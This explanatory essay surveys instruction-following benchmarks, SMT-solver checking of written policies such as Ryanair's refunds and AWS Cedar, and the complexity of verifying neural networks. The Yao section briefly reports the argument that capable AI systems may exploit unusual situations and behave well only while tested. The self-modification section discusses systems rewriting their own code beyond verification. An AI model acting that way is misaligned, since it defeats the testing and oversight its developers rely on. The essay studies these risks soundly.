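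The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. GPT-5, an earlier model from the same family as GPT-5.4, had scored over 99% on tests with just two levels. Some tasks may have been faulty, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that a perfect model could complete at least 80%.

To find out whether the priorities caused the trouble, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the programming tasks. The same number of instructions applied in the end in each version, but the number of priority levels rose from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Between the easiest and the hardest version, the success rate fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. In another experiment, they changed the priority numbers by up to three without changing their order. This should make no difference, but for five of six models, it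 changed the outcome of at least 8% of the tasks.

More reasoning helped. GPT-5.4's success on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at the highest setting.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva studied a simpler case, in which all the instructions are compatible, and tested how many a model can obey at once. The test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses 36 kinds of constraint that a computer program can check, such as writing an exact number of words, avoiding a certain letter, or beginning sentences in alphabetical order. Each prompt combines a topic with 1 to 12 of these constraints. Vasileva gave 4,527 prompts to 15 models and checked individual constraints about 370,000 times.

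The constraints in each prompt have to be compatible, so a program first screens random combinations. It uses three kinds of test:

- **Forbidden pairs.** Sentences can't alternate between short and long if each also has to be longer than the one before.
- **Arithmetic.** This test rejects the 50-word text with six long sentences.
- **Propagation.** If a text must include the word "telephone", it can't avoid the letter "e".

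The program rejects about 32% of random sets of four constraints, 82% of sets of eight and 98% of sets of twelve. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of constraints, because Vasileva designed the constraints and listed in advance how they might clash. A set that passes could still be impossible to satisfy for a reason that isn't on the list, and only an answer that satisfies every constraint would prove that it is possible. The high rejection rate isn't typical of real documents, since people try to write rules that fit together.

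With one constraint, the models succeeded 71% of the time on average. With eight, they satisfied 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of their answers. The share of answers meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus and at four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other 12 models, it fell below 50% at three or fewer.

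These figures don't cover the best models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, or slightly older ones such as Claude Opus 5. The thresholds also depend on how much text a model may produce. Most models had a limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) for the answer and any reasoning. When Vasileva gave Claude 4.7 Opus four times as many tokens, it rose from tenth place to second. A larger limit also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five.

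Vasileva also gave the models 444 deliberately impossible prompts, and their answers revealed unstated priorities. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, the models usually included the word and almost never avoided the letter.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying all of them is roughly the product of the chances of satisfying each. The pooled figures don't fit this. If the models satisfied each of eight constraints independently with a probability of 41%, they would satisfy all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸). The measured rate is 5.7%, about 70 times as high.

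Part of the gap comes from pooling models with very different success rates. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 80.2% of individual constraints, and 0.802⁸ is 17%. DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfied 12.1%, which gives it practically no chance of satisfying all eight. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging over the 15 models gives about 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. This is much closer to the measured rate, which is still almost four times as high.

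Weak correlations explain some of the rest. Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints fail together, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067. Even a correlation this small matters, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated outcomes, it raises the chance of meeting all eight constraints from 0.08% to 0.5% when each is met 41% of the time. Applying the same correlation to each AI model separately raises the average prediction from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

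The remainder probably comes from answers that fail as a whole, and from prompts that are easier than others of the same length. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible prompts were refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the tags that mark where its answer begins and ends, so the program also graded its reasoning. Over the whole test, Gemini satisfied 42.1% of individual constraints and all the constraints in 39.4% of prompts, so its answers usually met either all their constraints or none. Vasileva's average correlation barely reflects such models, because it uses the median over all models for each pair of constraints.

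Vasileva compares the rate of full success with the rate predicted if constraints were independent, and finds that full success is higher at almost every length. But the two rates also differ by 26 percentage points for prompts with only one constraint, where dependence between constraints can't be the cause. The prediction apparently uses each constraint's average success rate over prompts of all lengths, which is too low for short prompts.

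Most pairs of constraints are close to independent, but multiplying the average success rates greatly underestimates how often models satisfy every constraint. Vasileva's advice to make models more reliable on each constraint still makes sense. For some models, preventing refusals and missing tags would also help.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, report that constraints interfere with each other. They generate 11 answers to a prompt to estimate how satisfying one constraint affects the chance of satisfying another. If two constraints interfere, such as "comprehensive" and "within 200 words", they add an instruction that reconciles them, such as to use bullet points for key details. They also add instructions linking some constraints that seem unrelated. The added instructions reduced violations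 by 39% compared with plain prompts.

Eleven answers allow only a rough estimate, and the extra instructions might have helped even without any interference. The two studies also use different constraints. Length and thoroughness tend to conflict, while a forbidden word and a bulleted list don't. The graph that Zhao and colleagues build doesn't show the treewidth of the instructions, because its edges measure how a model behaves and their method then reduces it to a tree, which has treewidth 1 whatever the instructions are.

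### Easy to check, hard to obey

In the tests by Vasileva and by Zhang and colleagues, models often failed to obey instructions that a program could check in a fraction of a second. These failures are not evidence for Young's theorem, which concerns the search for a consistent interpretation when many terms constrain one another. The models failed 29% of the time even with a single constraint, where no such search is needed.

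Meeting a prompt's requirements sometimes takes little search. One of Vasileva's prompts, for example, required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus interpreted the task correctly, drafted sentences, counted their words and corrected them, but two of its three pairs of matching sentences were still off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B met the requirement exactly by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order. Claude's difficulty was counting accurately while it wrote.

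Even if a future model obeyed a hundred constraints every time, that would not show that checking consistency is easy for all rule sets. A model can be good at following compatible instructions without being able to tell whether an arbitrary set is compatible.

Checks that take little computation can also contain mistakes. An audit of Vasileva's programs found that one of them had wrongly failed 1,051 answers to logic puzzles because it misread their format. Vasileva corrected this error and two others, but left a fourth uncorrected. In a sample of answers marked as failing a task about putting items in order, about 27% were correct.

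A developer can still use such checks to make up for an unreliable model, by testing each answer and asking for another if it fails. Vasileva tried this with three models and up to five attempts per prompt. Retrying raised the number of constraints the models could handle by one or two. This was about two fifths of the gain that independent attempts would have brought, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. If every attempt fails, the system can withhold the answer, so for rules that a program can check correctly, an unreliable model leads to unanswered requests instead of broken rules.

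## Rules translated into logic and checked by a solver

Several companies and research groups already translate written rules into formulas and run solvers on them. These rules are narrower than those of an AI constitution, covering refunds, purchases and access to files, for example. But many come from ordinary prose, so running solvers on them is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people's instructions are hard to check.

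### An airline's refund rules

Most of these systems use an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which is a SAT solver extended with theories such as arithmetic and text strings. It treats a comparison such as "the delay is at least five hours" as a true-or-false variable and searches for an assignment as a SAT solver would. A separate arithmetic procedure then tests whether any numbers fit the assignment. If the assignment makes both "at least five hours" and "under three hours" true, the solver adds a clause that forbids the combination and continues searching.

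An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, tested an Amazon product of this kind on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. A simplified part of that policy shows the steps:

1. **Extract the rules.** Passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Passengers whom the airline refused to board get one. So do passengers whose flight left at least five hours late.
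2. **Define variables.** Let o mean that the flight operated, n that the passenger didn't travel, b that the airline refused boarding, and r that the passenger gets a refund. Let d be the delay in hours.
3. **Encode the rules.** They become (¬o ∨ ¬n ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬b ∨ r) ∧ (¬(d ≥ 5) ∨ r).
4. **Ask a question.** To test the claim that a passenger with a six-hour delay gets a refund, add d = 6 and the opposite of the claim, ¬r.
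5. **Read the result.** The solver finds no solution, so the claim follows from the rules. A solution would have been a counterexample, meaning a situation that fits the rules but makes the claim false.

Now suppose that the airline refuses to board a passenger and the flight leaves without them. Adding o, n and b makes the formula unsatisfiable, because the first rule forbids the refund and the second requires it. The solver can return these two rules as an unsat core, a conflicting subset of the constraints. If the core includes unnecessary constraints, a program can remove them one at a time. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave such cores to language models that had contradicted themselves across related questions. The share of question sets with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%.

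The automatic translation introduced this contradiction. Ryanair's policy begins with the general rule and lists exceptions in a later section, and the translation missed the connection. With the exception added, the first clause becomes (¬o ∨ ¬n ∨ b ∨ ¬r), and the conflict disappears.

Testing a claim this way can be harder than checking the library assistant's compliance, because a passenger's question leaves many facts unspecified. The solver has to show that the claim holds whatever those facts are, which is coNP-hard in general. Showing this is trivial for these three rules, which are all Horn clauses if we treat "d ≥ 5" as a variable.

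### A billion solver calls a day

Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day. Many of these calls analyse access policies, which determine who may use a customer's data. A tool called Zelkova translates a policy into a formula and can establish, for example, whether the policy lets the public read a set of files.

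Access policies can contain wildcards, which stand for any string of characters. Wildcards make the problem Zelkova solves PSPACE-complete, so its worst cases are at least as hard as those of Young's consistency check. Yet calls to Zelkova typically take between a few hundred milliseconds and tens of seconds. Zelkova runs several solvers on the same formula and uses the first answer returned.

Timeouts do occur. If no solver finishes within the time limit, Zelkova has to treat the files as possibly public. A service that blocks public access may then lock out the customer's own staff, although nobody has changed the policy. When Amazon's engineers tested a new version of one solver, it settled some formulas that the old version couldn't but timed out on others that the old version could, so they kept both versions.

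Another obstacle, unrelated to computing time, was that customers didn't want to write a formal description of what their policies should achieve. So the engineers changed the software to list who has access from outside, and customers decide whether they intended that access.

AWS later designed a policy language, Cedar, to make this kind of analysis easier. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoding that captures a policy's meaning exactly and uses only theories for which a solver can, in principle, always reach an answer. For policies from their example applications, encoding and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

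One example is a to-do list app. The original policies let any user create lists and see their own, but a separate policy forbids interns from creating them. Someone tries to simplify this by moving the exception for interns into the general permission. The solver finds a request that the two versions treat differently. When an intern asks to see his own lists, the original version allows it and the new one refuses, because the exception now covers seeing lists as well as creating them.

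Amazon also uses Cedar to control AI agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that checks every tool call against policies before the call goes through. Administrators can write rules in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar. A solver then looks for likely mistakes, such as a permission that never applies because it requires a customer to be in both the "Gold" and the "Platinum" tier.

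It also compares policies with one another. Suppose one policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Prohibitions always override permissions in Cedar, so the first policy has no effect. The solver can prove this, but a person has to decide which policy is wrong.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

The product that An and colleagues describe, Automated Reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. A language model first turns the policy into variables and rules, which the company's experts can correct. When the chatbot later answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim.

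A solver tests whether the three translations of an answer agree. By default, the system can approve the answer only if all three agree. If two of them differ, the system reports a situation that satisfies one but not the other. This resembles a small uniqueness check, applied to an answer instead of a rule set.

An and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot says this isn't enough. The low-season fee is $37.50, a 40% senior discount reduces it to $22.50, a processing fee adds $10, and a 10% tax brings the total to $35.75. But visitors can buy credits at 60 cents each and use them as dollars, though this limits the discount to 25%. The fee before tax is then $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9 and cover $15 of it, so the visitor spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. The solver found this counterexample,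 but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the chatbot's answer.

In a larger test, An and colleagues used 563 questions and answers about public documents and ran each three times. Nobody had corrected the translated policies.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Other answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| One translation and a solver | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 27 of 558 (4.8%) |
| Three agreeing translations and a solver | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
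| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, no solver | 622 of 1,131 (55.0%) | 49 of 558 (8.8%) |

An and colleagues report 99.4% soundness for the middle row, because only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrongful approvals. They acknowledge that a system that never approved anything would score 100% by this measure. Of the answers the system approved, about one in eighteen was wrong.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In this test, the system recognised fewer than a sixth of the correct responses, and only the soundness figure came close to 99%. Low approval rates may still be acceptable for a bank or an insurer, which can have the chatbot revise a rejected answer or pass the question to an employee.

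### MANTRA

An agent's instructions often concern the order of its actions, which a check of its final answer can't cover. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, translate procedural manuals into tests for the sequence of tool calls an agent makes. Their system, also called MANTRA, asks a language model for two separate translations of the same part of a manual:

- a list of checks for a particular task, such as "the agent must look in the inventory"
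- a model of the tools, with the conditions for using each one and its effects

Both become SMT formulas about sequences of at most 16 tool calls. For each position in the sequence, the formulas have variables for the tool, its inputs and the state of the world. A rule that one call must come before another becomes a choice among the 120 possible pairs of positions.

The solver first searches for a sequence that passes all the checks but breaks a condition in the model of the tools. In one task, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The checks required the agent to look in the inventory and to assign a warehouse worker, but they didn't specify the order. The solver returned a sequence that assigned the worker first, which the model of the tools forbids. The language model then added the missing rule about order.

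A second search looks for checks that are too strict. For each check, it tests whether a sequence allowed by the model could fail only that check. If so, a language model decides whether to remove the check.

Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the translations and allowed up to five rounds of repairs:

| Manual | Words | Tools | Test cases generated | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 566 | 20 | 166 | 63 |
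| Video-game guide | 1,338 | 23 | 162 | 47 |
| Airline cabin safety | 16,644 | 148 | 164 | 43 |
| Retail | 1,158 | 16 | 75 | 44 |
| Airline bookings | 1,313 | 14 | 80 | 57 |
| Telecoms | 3,715 | 13 | 56 | 31 |

They kept 285 of 703 cases, or 41%. The solver's approval was a fairly reliable sign of quality, since they removed only 12 of the 297 cases that passed both searches. The language model had not made the same mistake in both translations in any of those 12.

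Anand and colleagues limited sequences to 16 calls partly because the solver needed much more time for longer ones, especially when it had to prove that no conflict existed. Their check would therefore miss a conflict that first appears at the seventeenth call.

### Timeouts and mistranslations

Translation seems to limit the systems that start from prose far more than solving time does. When An and colleagues required three translations to agree, they lost almost half of the correct approvals. Their system averages 5 to 15 seconds per answer, which they attribute to calls to language models.

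An and colleagues also had a language model revise rejected answers in up to five rounds, using the checker's feedback. The model succeeded with 69% of the answers that were true in some situations and false in others, because it could add the missing condition. It succeeded with only 25% of the answers whose translations had disagreed. They found that correcting the translated policy worked better in these cases, since the policy often lacked a variable or had two with overlapping meanings. The system can also report that an answer is too complex to check, but their breakdown has no category for this verdict, so such answers were probably rare or absent.

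Better translations helped even when the solver stayed the same. After several hours of corrections to the translation of the Ryanair policy, the system approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and no wrong ones, down from two. About two thirds of these test questions were available during the corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. MANTRA validated about half of the cases after five rounds with GPT-5.4, but only 11 of 48 after thirteen rounds with the weaker Qwen3.6.

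In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write better formulas for the SMT solver Z3. Training raised the share of problems that the smallest model solved in all four attempts from 64% to 92%. Some of that gain may come from better reasoning in general.

Some translation problems come from the original text. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined datasets that pair English sentences with formulas about sequences of events, which researchers use to test translation. It found so many ambiguities and inconsistencies that it removed 48% of the data. When it translated driving laws, the main difficulty was a lack of suitable basic statements for building the formulas.

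AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a policy translated from prose may time out or prove too complex if it has too many variables or uses arithmetic such as exponents. But a long document doesn't have to produce an enormous formula. An and colleagues turned 274 pages into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables, about as many variables as the Model Spec might need. In June 2026, AWS added a tool for customers who often get ambiguous translations, according to its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

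Zelkova's main difficulties were different. Its policies are already in a formal language, so they don't need to be translated from prose, and solving time matters more. Whalen adds that some of Amazon's formulas about computer code and hardware are at the limit of what solvers can handle.

### A proof about the wrong formula

A solver's proof is about the formula it receives. To apply the result to the written policy, someone also has to show that the formula has the same meaning as the policy. The solver can't do this because the policy isn't a formula.

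Suppose the translation of Ryanair's rules leaves out passengers whom the airline refused to board. The chatbot tells one of them that there is no refund because the flight operated without them. The solver correctly proves that this follows from the translated rules, but the passenger still loses money that the airline owes them.

Contradictory rules are even more dangerous, because every claim follows from a contradiction. With the original three rules, a solver could prove both that this passenger gets a refund and that they don't. Ganguly and colleagues therefore require that the premises be satisfiable on their own and become unsatisfiable when the claim's negation is added. Amazon's system also checks for contradictory premises before it approves an answer.

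A missing variable is harder to detect. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to hand in homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the system may approve the claim.

Comparing independent translations catches mistakes that only one translator makes, but not a misreading they share. It also can't settle what an unclear rule was meant to achieve. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it isn't clear whether this applies to those who took the delayed flight. Even if the translators agreed on an answer, only the airline would know whether it was right.

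### Restricted languages

A sceptic could reply that these systems work because their designers restricted the language until checking became feasible. Cutler and colleagues describe a tension between how much a language can express and how precisely a tool can analyse it. Cedar has no general loops, Salla and colleagues translate policies only into forms that a solver can always decide, and MANTRA stops at 16 calls. AWS tells customers to supply clear, well-structured documents and limit each policy to one subject. It chose Cedar for agents partly because "natural language is too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure".

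Companies use such tools where their rules already resemble logic, and their other rules never reach a solver. This is a good reason not to treat these results as representative of ordinary instructions.

But the restrictions don't remove the hard cases. A Cedar policy can combine true-or-false facts with "and", "or" and "not", so anyone could write a 3-SAT formula as the condition for a permission. Deciding whether that permission ever applies is NP-hard. Amazon's chatbot checker lets rules multiply whole-number variables, which makes the general problem undecidable. The restrictions therefore can't fully explain why these systems are fast. The policies people write must also be much easier to check than the worst ones they could write, although Cedar's average of 75 milliseconds comes from only a few example applications.

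The languages are also expanding to cover sequences of requests. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar evaluates each request separately, but companies often want rules that limit an agent's total spending or ban it from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential data. A newer language, Dogwood, adds such rules, and AWS's *Temporal policies* describes how they take a session's history into account. Applying one of these rules to a single request requires only a record of what has happened so far, but proving that a set of them can never conflict requires considering every possible history, a problem that is PSPACE-complete for standard temporal logics.

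The sceptic's point is harder to answer for an instruction such as "avoid harm". A translator can represent "harmful" as a variable, and a solver can then work out how the instruction interacts with rules about privacy or refunds. But the solver can't judge whether a particular reply is harmful, and that judgment was also the difficult part of the list of harms from *Constitutional AI*.

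## Proofs about the model that must follow the rules

A solver can prove that an airline's refund rules never conflict, but the chatbot that applies them may still get them wrong. A separate check of the chatbot's neural network would determine whether it obeys the rules on every possible input. Rules with a simple structure don't make this check easy, because its variables are the network's inputs and internal values, not the terms in the rules. The treewidth of the rule set therefore doesn't measure how hard the check is.

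### A single rule can be hard to check

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. It outputs the sum z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, written as max(0, z).

A small ReLU network can encode the formula that illustrated Young's proof:

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

Its three inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and it has two outputs:

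- **y₁ tests the clauses.** The first clause is false only if x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. The neuron max(0, x₁ + x₃ − x₂ − 1) does the same for the second clause. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of both neurons.
- **y₂ tests for fractions.** For each input x, two more neurons compute x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these values.

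The network has one rule, which is that it must never output y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 together. An input breaks this rule exactly when it satisfies the formula. This construction works for any 3-SAT formula, so the model check is hard even for a single rule with no ambiguous terms. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark with 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas.

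Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input that makes a ReLU network break a rule is NP-complete if the rule consists of linear inequalities. Proving that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and more outputs than inputs. The 2024 paper shows that finding such an input is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

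The network's own treewidth doesn't help either. Each network in ACAS Xu, a well-known family of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, has six layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron takes input from the whole layer before it, so the interaction graph joins all 100 neurons of two neighbouring layers to one another, and its treewidth is at least 99. The neurons' values are also real numbers, so no table could list them all.

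Key terms are more promising. A neuron is either on and outputs its sum, or off and outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes every neuron's state, only linear inequalities remain, which a computer can check quickly. The states therefore act like a strong backdoor set, although 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states.

### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

The best verifiers calculate bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output y is the sum of the two neurons, and the rule is that y must not exceed 1.5.

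1. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the rule.
2. The verifier splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.
3. In the first case the second neuron is off, and in the second case the first one is. Either way, y is at most 1, so the rule holds for every x.

A neuron such as max(0, x + 3) would be on for every allowed x, so the verifier would never have to split on it. If most of a network's neurons are stable like this, the verifier has few cases to check. The proof also covers infinitely many inputs, although the verifier didn't run the network on any of them.

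### Transformers that count

To prove their EXPSPACE-completeness result, Bergsträßer and colleagues built a simplified transformer that accepts an input only if a counter in the input goes up by one at every step. One attention layer checks each step by comparing the current number with the previous one. Another layer finds the last place where the counter had its current value. Together, these layers let a small transformer check the steps of a computation that uses an exponentially large memory.

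This depends on finding the *most recent* match. If every layer looks only backwards and must pick the earliest of several equally good matches, the problem is in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other kinds of transformer that can't encode large counters and so might be easier to verify.

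They also prove that deciding whether two of their simplified transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. A developer who wants to guarantee that an update hasn't changed a model's behaviour would face this problem in general. They cite Sälzer and colleagues, who recently proved that verification is undecidable for transformers with the usual softmax attention if the numbers inside them can have any finite precision.

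Because deployed models have fixed precision and context windows, a prompt that makes one break a rule is a short certificate of the violation. If the rule is easy to evaluate, the search for such a prompt is in NP, far below EXPSPACE. Exhaustive search is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no verification procedure can have all of these properties:

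- **Soundness:** it certifies only aligned systems.
- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers an unlimited range of inputs.
- **Tractability:** its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal gives a method for each pair of properties. An SMT solver that works through every case is sound and general but slow. A solver that checks only a bounded range of inputs is sound and tractable. A reward model, which scores a system using learned human preferences, is general and tractable but gives some misaligned systems high scores.

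The first pair is possible for feedforward networks but not for systems that can simulate any computer program, where the problem is undecidable. The second is tractable only because Agarwal also fixes the size of the network. Katz's hardness result already holds for bounded inputs, so bounding the inputs alone doesn't make larger networks tractable. A better example would be a verifier that calculates bounds and never splits. It runs in polynomial time and never certifies a bad network, but it often returns "unknown".

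Agarwal acknowledges that earlier work had established each barrier and presents their combination as new. For feedforward networks, though, the first barrier is enough to prove the trilemma if P and NP differ, because a procedure that gave the right verdict on every network in polynomial time would solve an NP-hard problem.

The other two barriers are weaker than they look. One relies on pairs of networks that behave identically on all inputs but differ in alignment. This contradicts another condition of the theorem, that alignment depends only on what a system computes. Agarwal's evidence for such pairs comes from systems that agree on their training data but behave differently on other inputs.

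The remaining barrier applies to testing, because a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs and two different systems might agree on all of them. But a verifier can also read the network's weights, and the proof about y shows that a few calculations can cover infinitely many inputs.

### Yao's threshold

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete by a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. The system in the proof takes m true-or-false inputs and behaves safely exactly when they make the formula true, so it is safe on all inputs only if the formula is always true. The method is standard, and the conclusion closely resembles Katz's.

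Yao adds that the hardness remains if the share of inputs allowed to be unsafe is below 2⁻ᵐ. This tolerance doesn't permit a single failure, because one unsafe input out of 2ᵐ already exceeds the limit.

Yao then argues that the failure rates society would demand, such as one in a billion, fall "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem covers only failure rates below 2⁻ᵐ, a threshold that shrinks as m grows, so it doesn't cover one in a billion once m reaches 30. At m = 29, the largest case it does cover, a system has about 537 million possible combinations of true-or-false inputs, and a tester could try them all.

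For larger systems, random tests can estimate the failure rate. If three billion random inputs produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. This estimate is of little use if the system faces inputs unlike those in the test. Deciding exactly whether the rate exceeds a limit can also still be hard.

Yao also anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare. Programmers use the sorting method Quicksort, for example, even though its worst case is slow. Yao replies that capable AI systems search for unusual situations to exploit, may behave well only while people test them, and could cause a catastrophe with one mistake.

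These are good reasons to want a guarantee that covers every input, but they don't show that such a guarantee is hard to obtain. Yao's reply confuses the worst input for the model with the worst model for the verifier. The proof that y never exceeds 1.5 holds for any input an adversary might choose, and it took three steps. Yao's argument would apply to how hard verification is if someone, or the AI system itself, had deliberately built the network to be hard to verify.

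### Systems that modify themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines undecidability with PSPACE-hardness. Rice's theorem makes verification undecidable for arbitrary programs. Verification is still undecidable for finite systems if the verifier has to prove that a property holds for *all* of them, as Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For one fixed finite system, verification is decidable, but Gumbau Mezquita calls it PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Like NP-hardness, PSPACE-hardness can only refer to a family of systems or properties.

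All of this restates known theorems, but Gumbau Mezquita adds a result about systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can always predict whether a system that is safe today will still be safe after it replaces its own code. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the next change". The paper concludes that a certificate can remain valid automatically only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

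A developer can avoid this problem by fixing the weights at release and checking each new version separately. A developer could also design a self-modifying system to adopt only changes it has proved safe, but it would then reject some harmless improvements because it couldn't prove their safety.

Großmann acknowledges that results of this kind limit general procedures but not every restricted system. Finding out whether trained networks are among the easier cases requires measurement.

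### What verifiers can prove today

In July 2026, 13 programs competed on 3,373 problems in the main track of the annual neural-network verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds without splitting into cases found only 544 proofs, so splitting matters a great deal. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

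The networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, but most of the properties were narrow. A typical problem is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Proofs that covered a network's whole input range were for networks with few inputs. One benchmark, for instance, covers all states of simple control systems with two to six inputs.

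Transformers are harder to verify. The two image classifiers in the competition's transformer benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their creators made them shallow and narrow because larger ones were too difficult to verify. The benchmark's problems allow each colour value in an image to change by at most one step out of 255.

The benchmark closest to a chatbot's rules includes the task of recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The benchmark includes several rewordings of each sentence and defines the smallest box around the resulting points. A verifier tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language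 model that produces the numbers, or rewordings whose points fall outside the box.

Eight of the 13 programs also gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the program that came fourth did so 94 times. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that another program can check, as the SAT Competition does, but the organisers want to introduce them eventually.

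The 94% success rate partly reflects the choice of problems, since participants vote on the benchmarks and creators can adjust the size of their networks. A better test of difficulty is a set of 60,000 problems about six image classifiers whose training aimed to make their robustness provable. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each problem. The table shows how often it ran out of time:

| Images and largest change per colour value | Standard network | Wider network |
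|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

So the verifier settled most problems even for networks of this kind, far more than the worst case would suggest. But in two of the three rows, widening the network made timeouts much more common. Even the best classifier labelled only 85% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 60%.

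### Which structure would help a verifier

The number of inputs also matters a great deal in theory. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off along a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide the input space into regions. The network is linear within each region, so a verifier can check the regions one at a time. With 128 neurons and two inputs, there are at most 8,257 regions. With the same number of neurons and 30 inputs, as in the sentence benchmark, there can be about 2 × 10²⁹.

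*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that such simple enumeration is "basically best possible" as the number of inputs grows. Its precise bound on running time relied on ETH, so that bound is no longer supported. Its W[1]-hardness result doesn't depend on ETH, so an algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs remains unlikely.

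Verification is still hard in the worst case for sparse networks, even when each neuron has only a few non-zero weights and those weights are small. The paper suggests training methods that guarantee efficient verification, or special architectures such as input-convex networks. The output of an input-convex network never curves downwards as the input changes, so if a verifier finds an input whose output is the lowest nearby, no other input gives a lower one.

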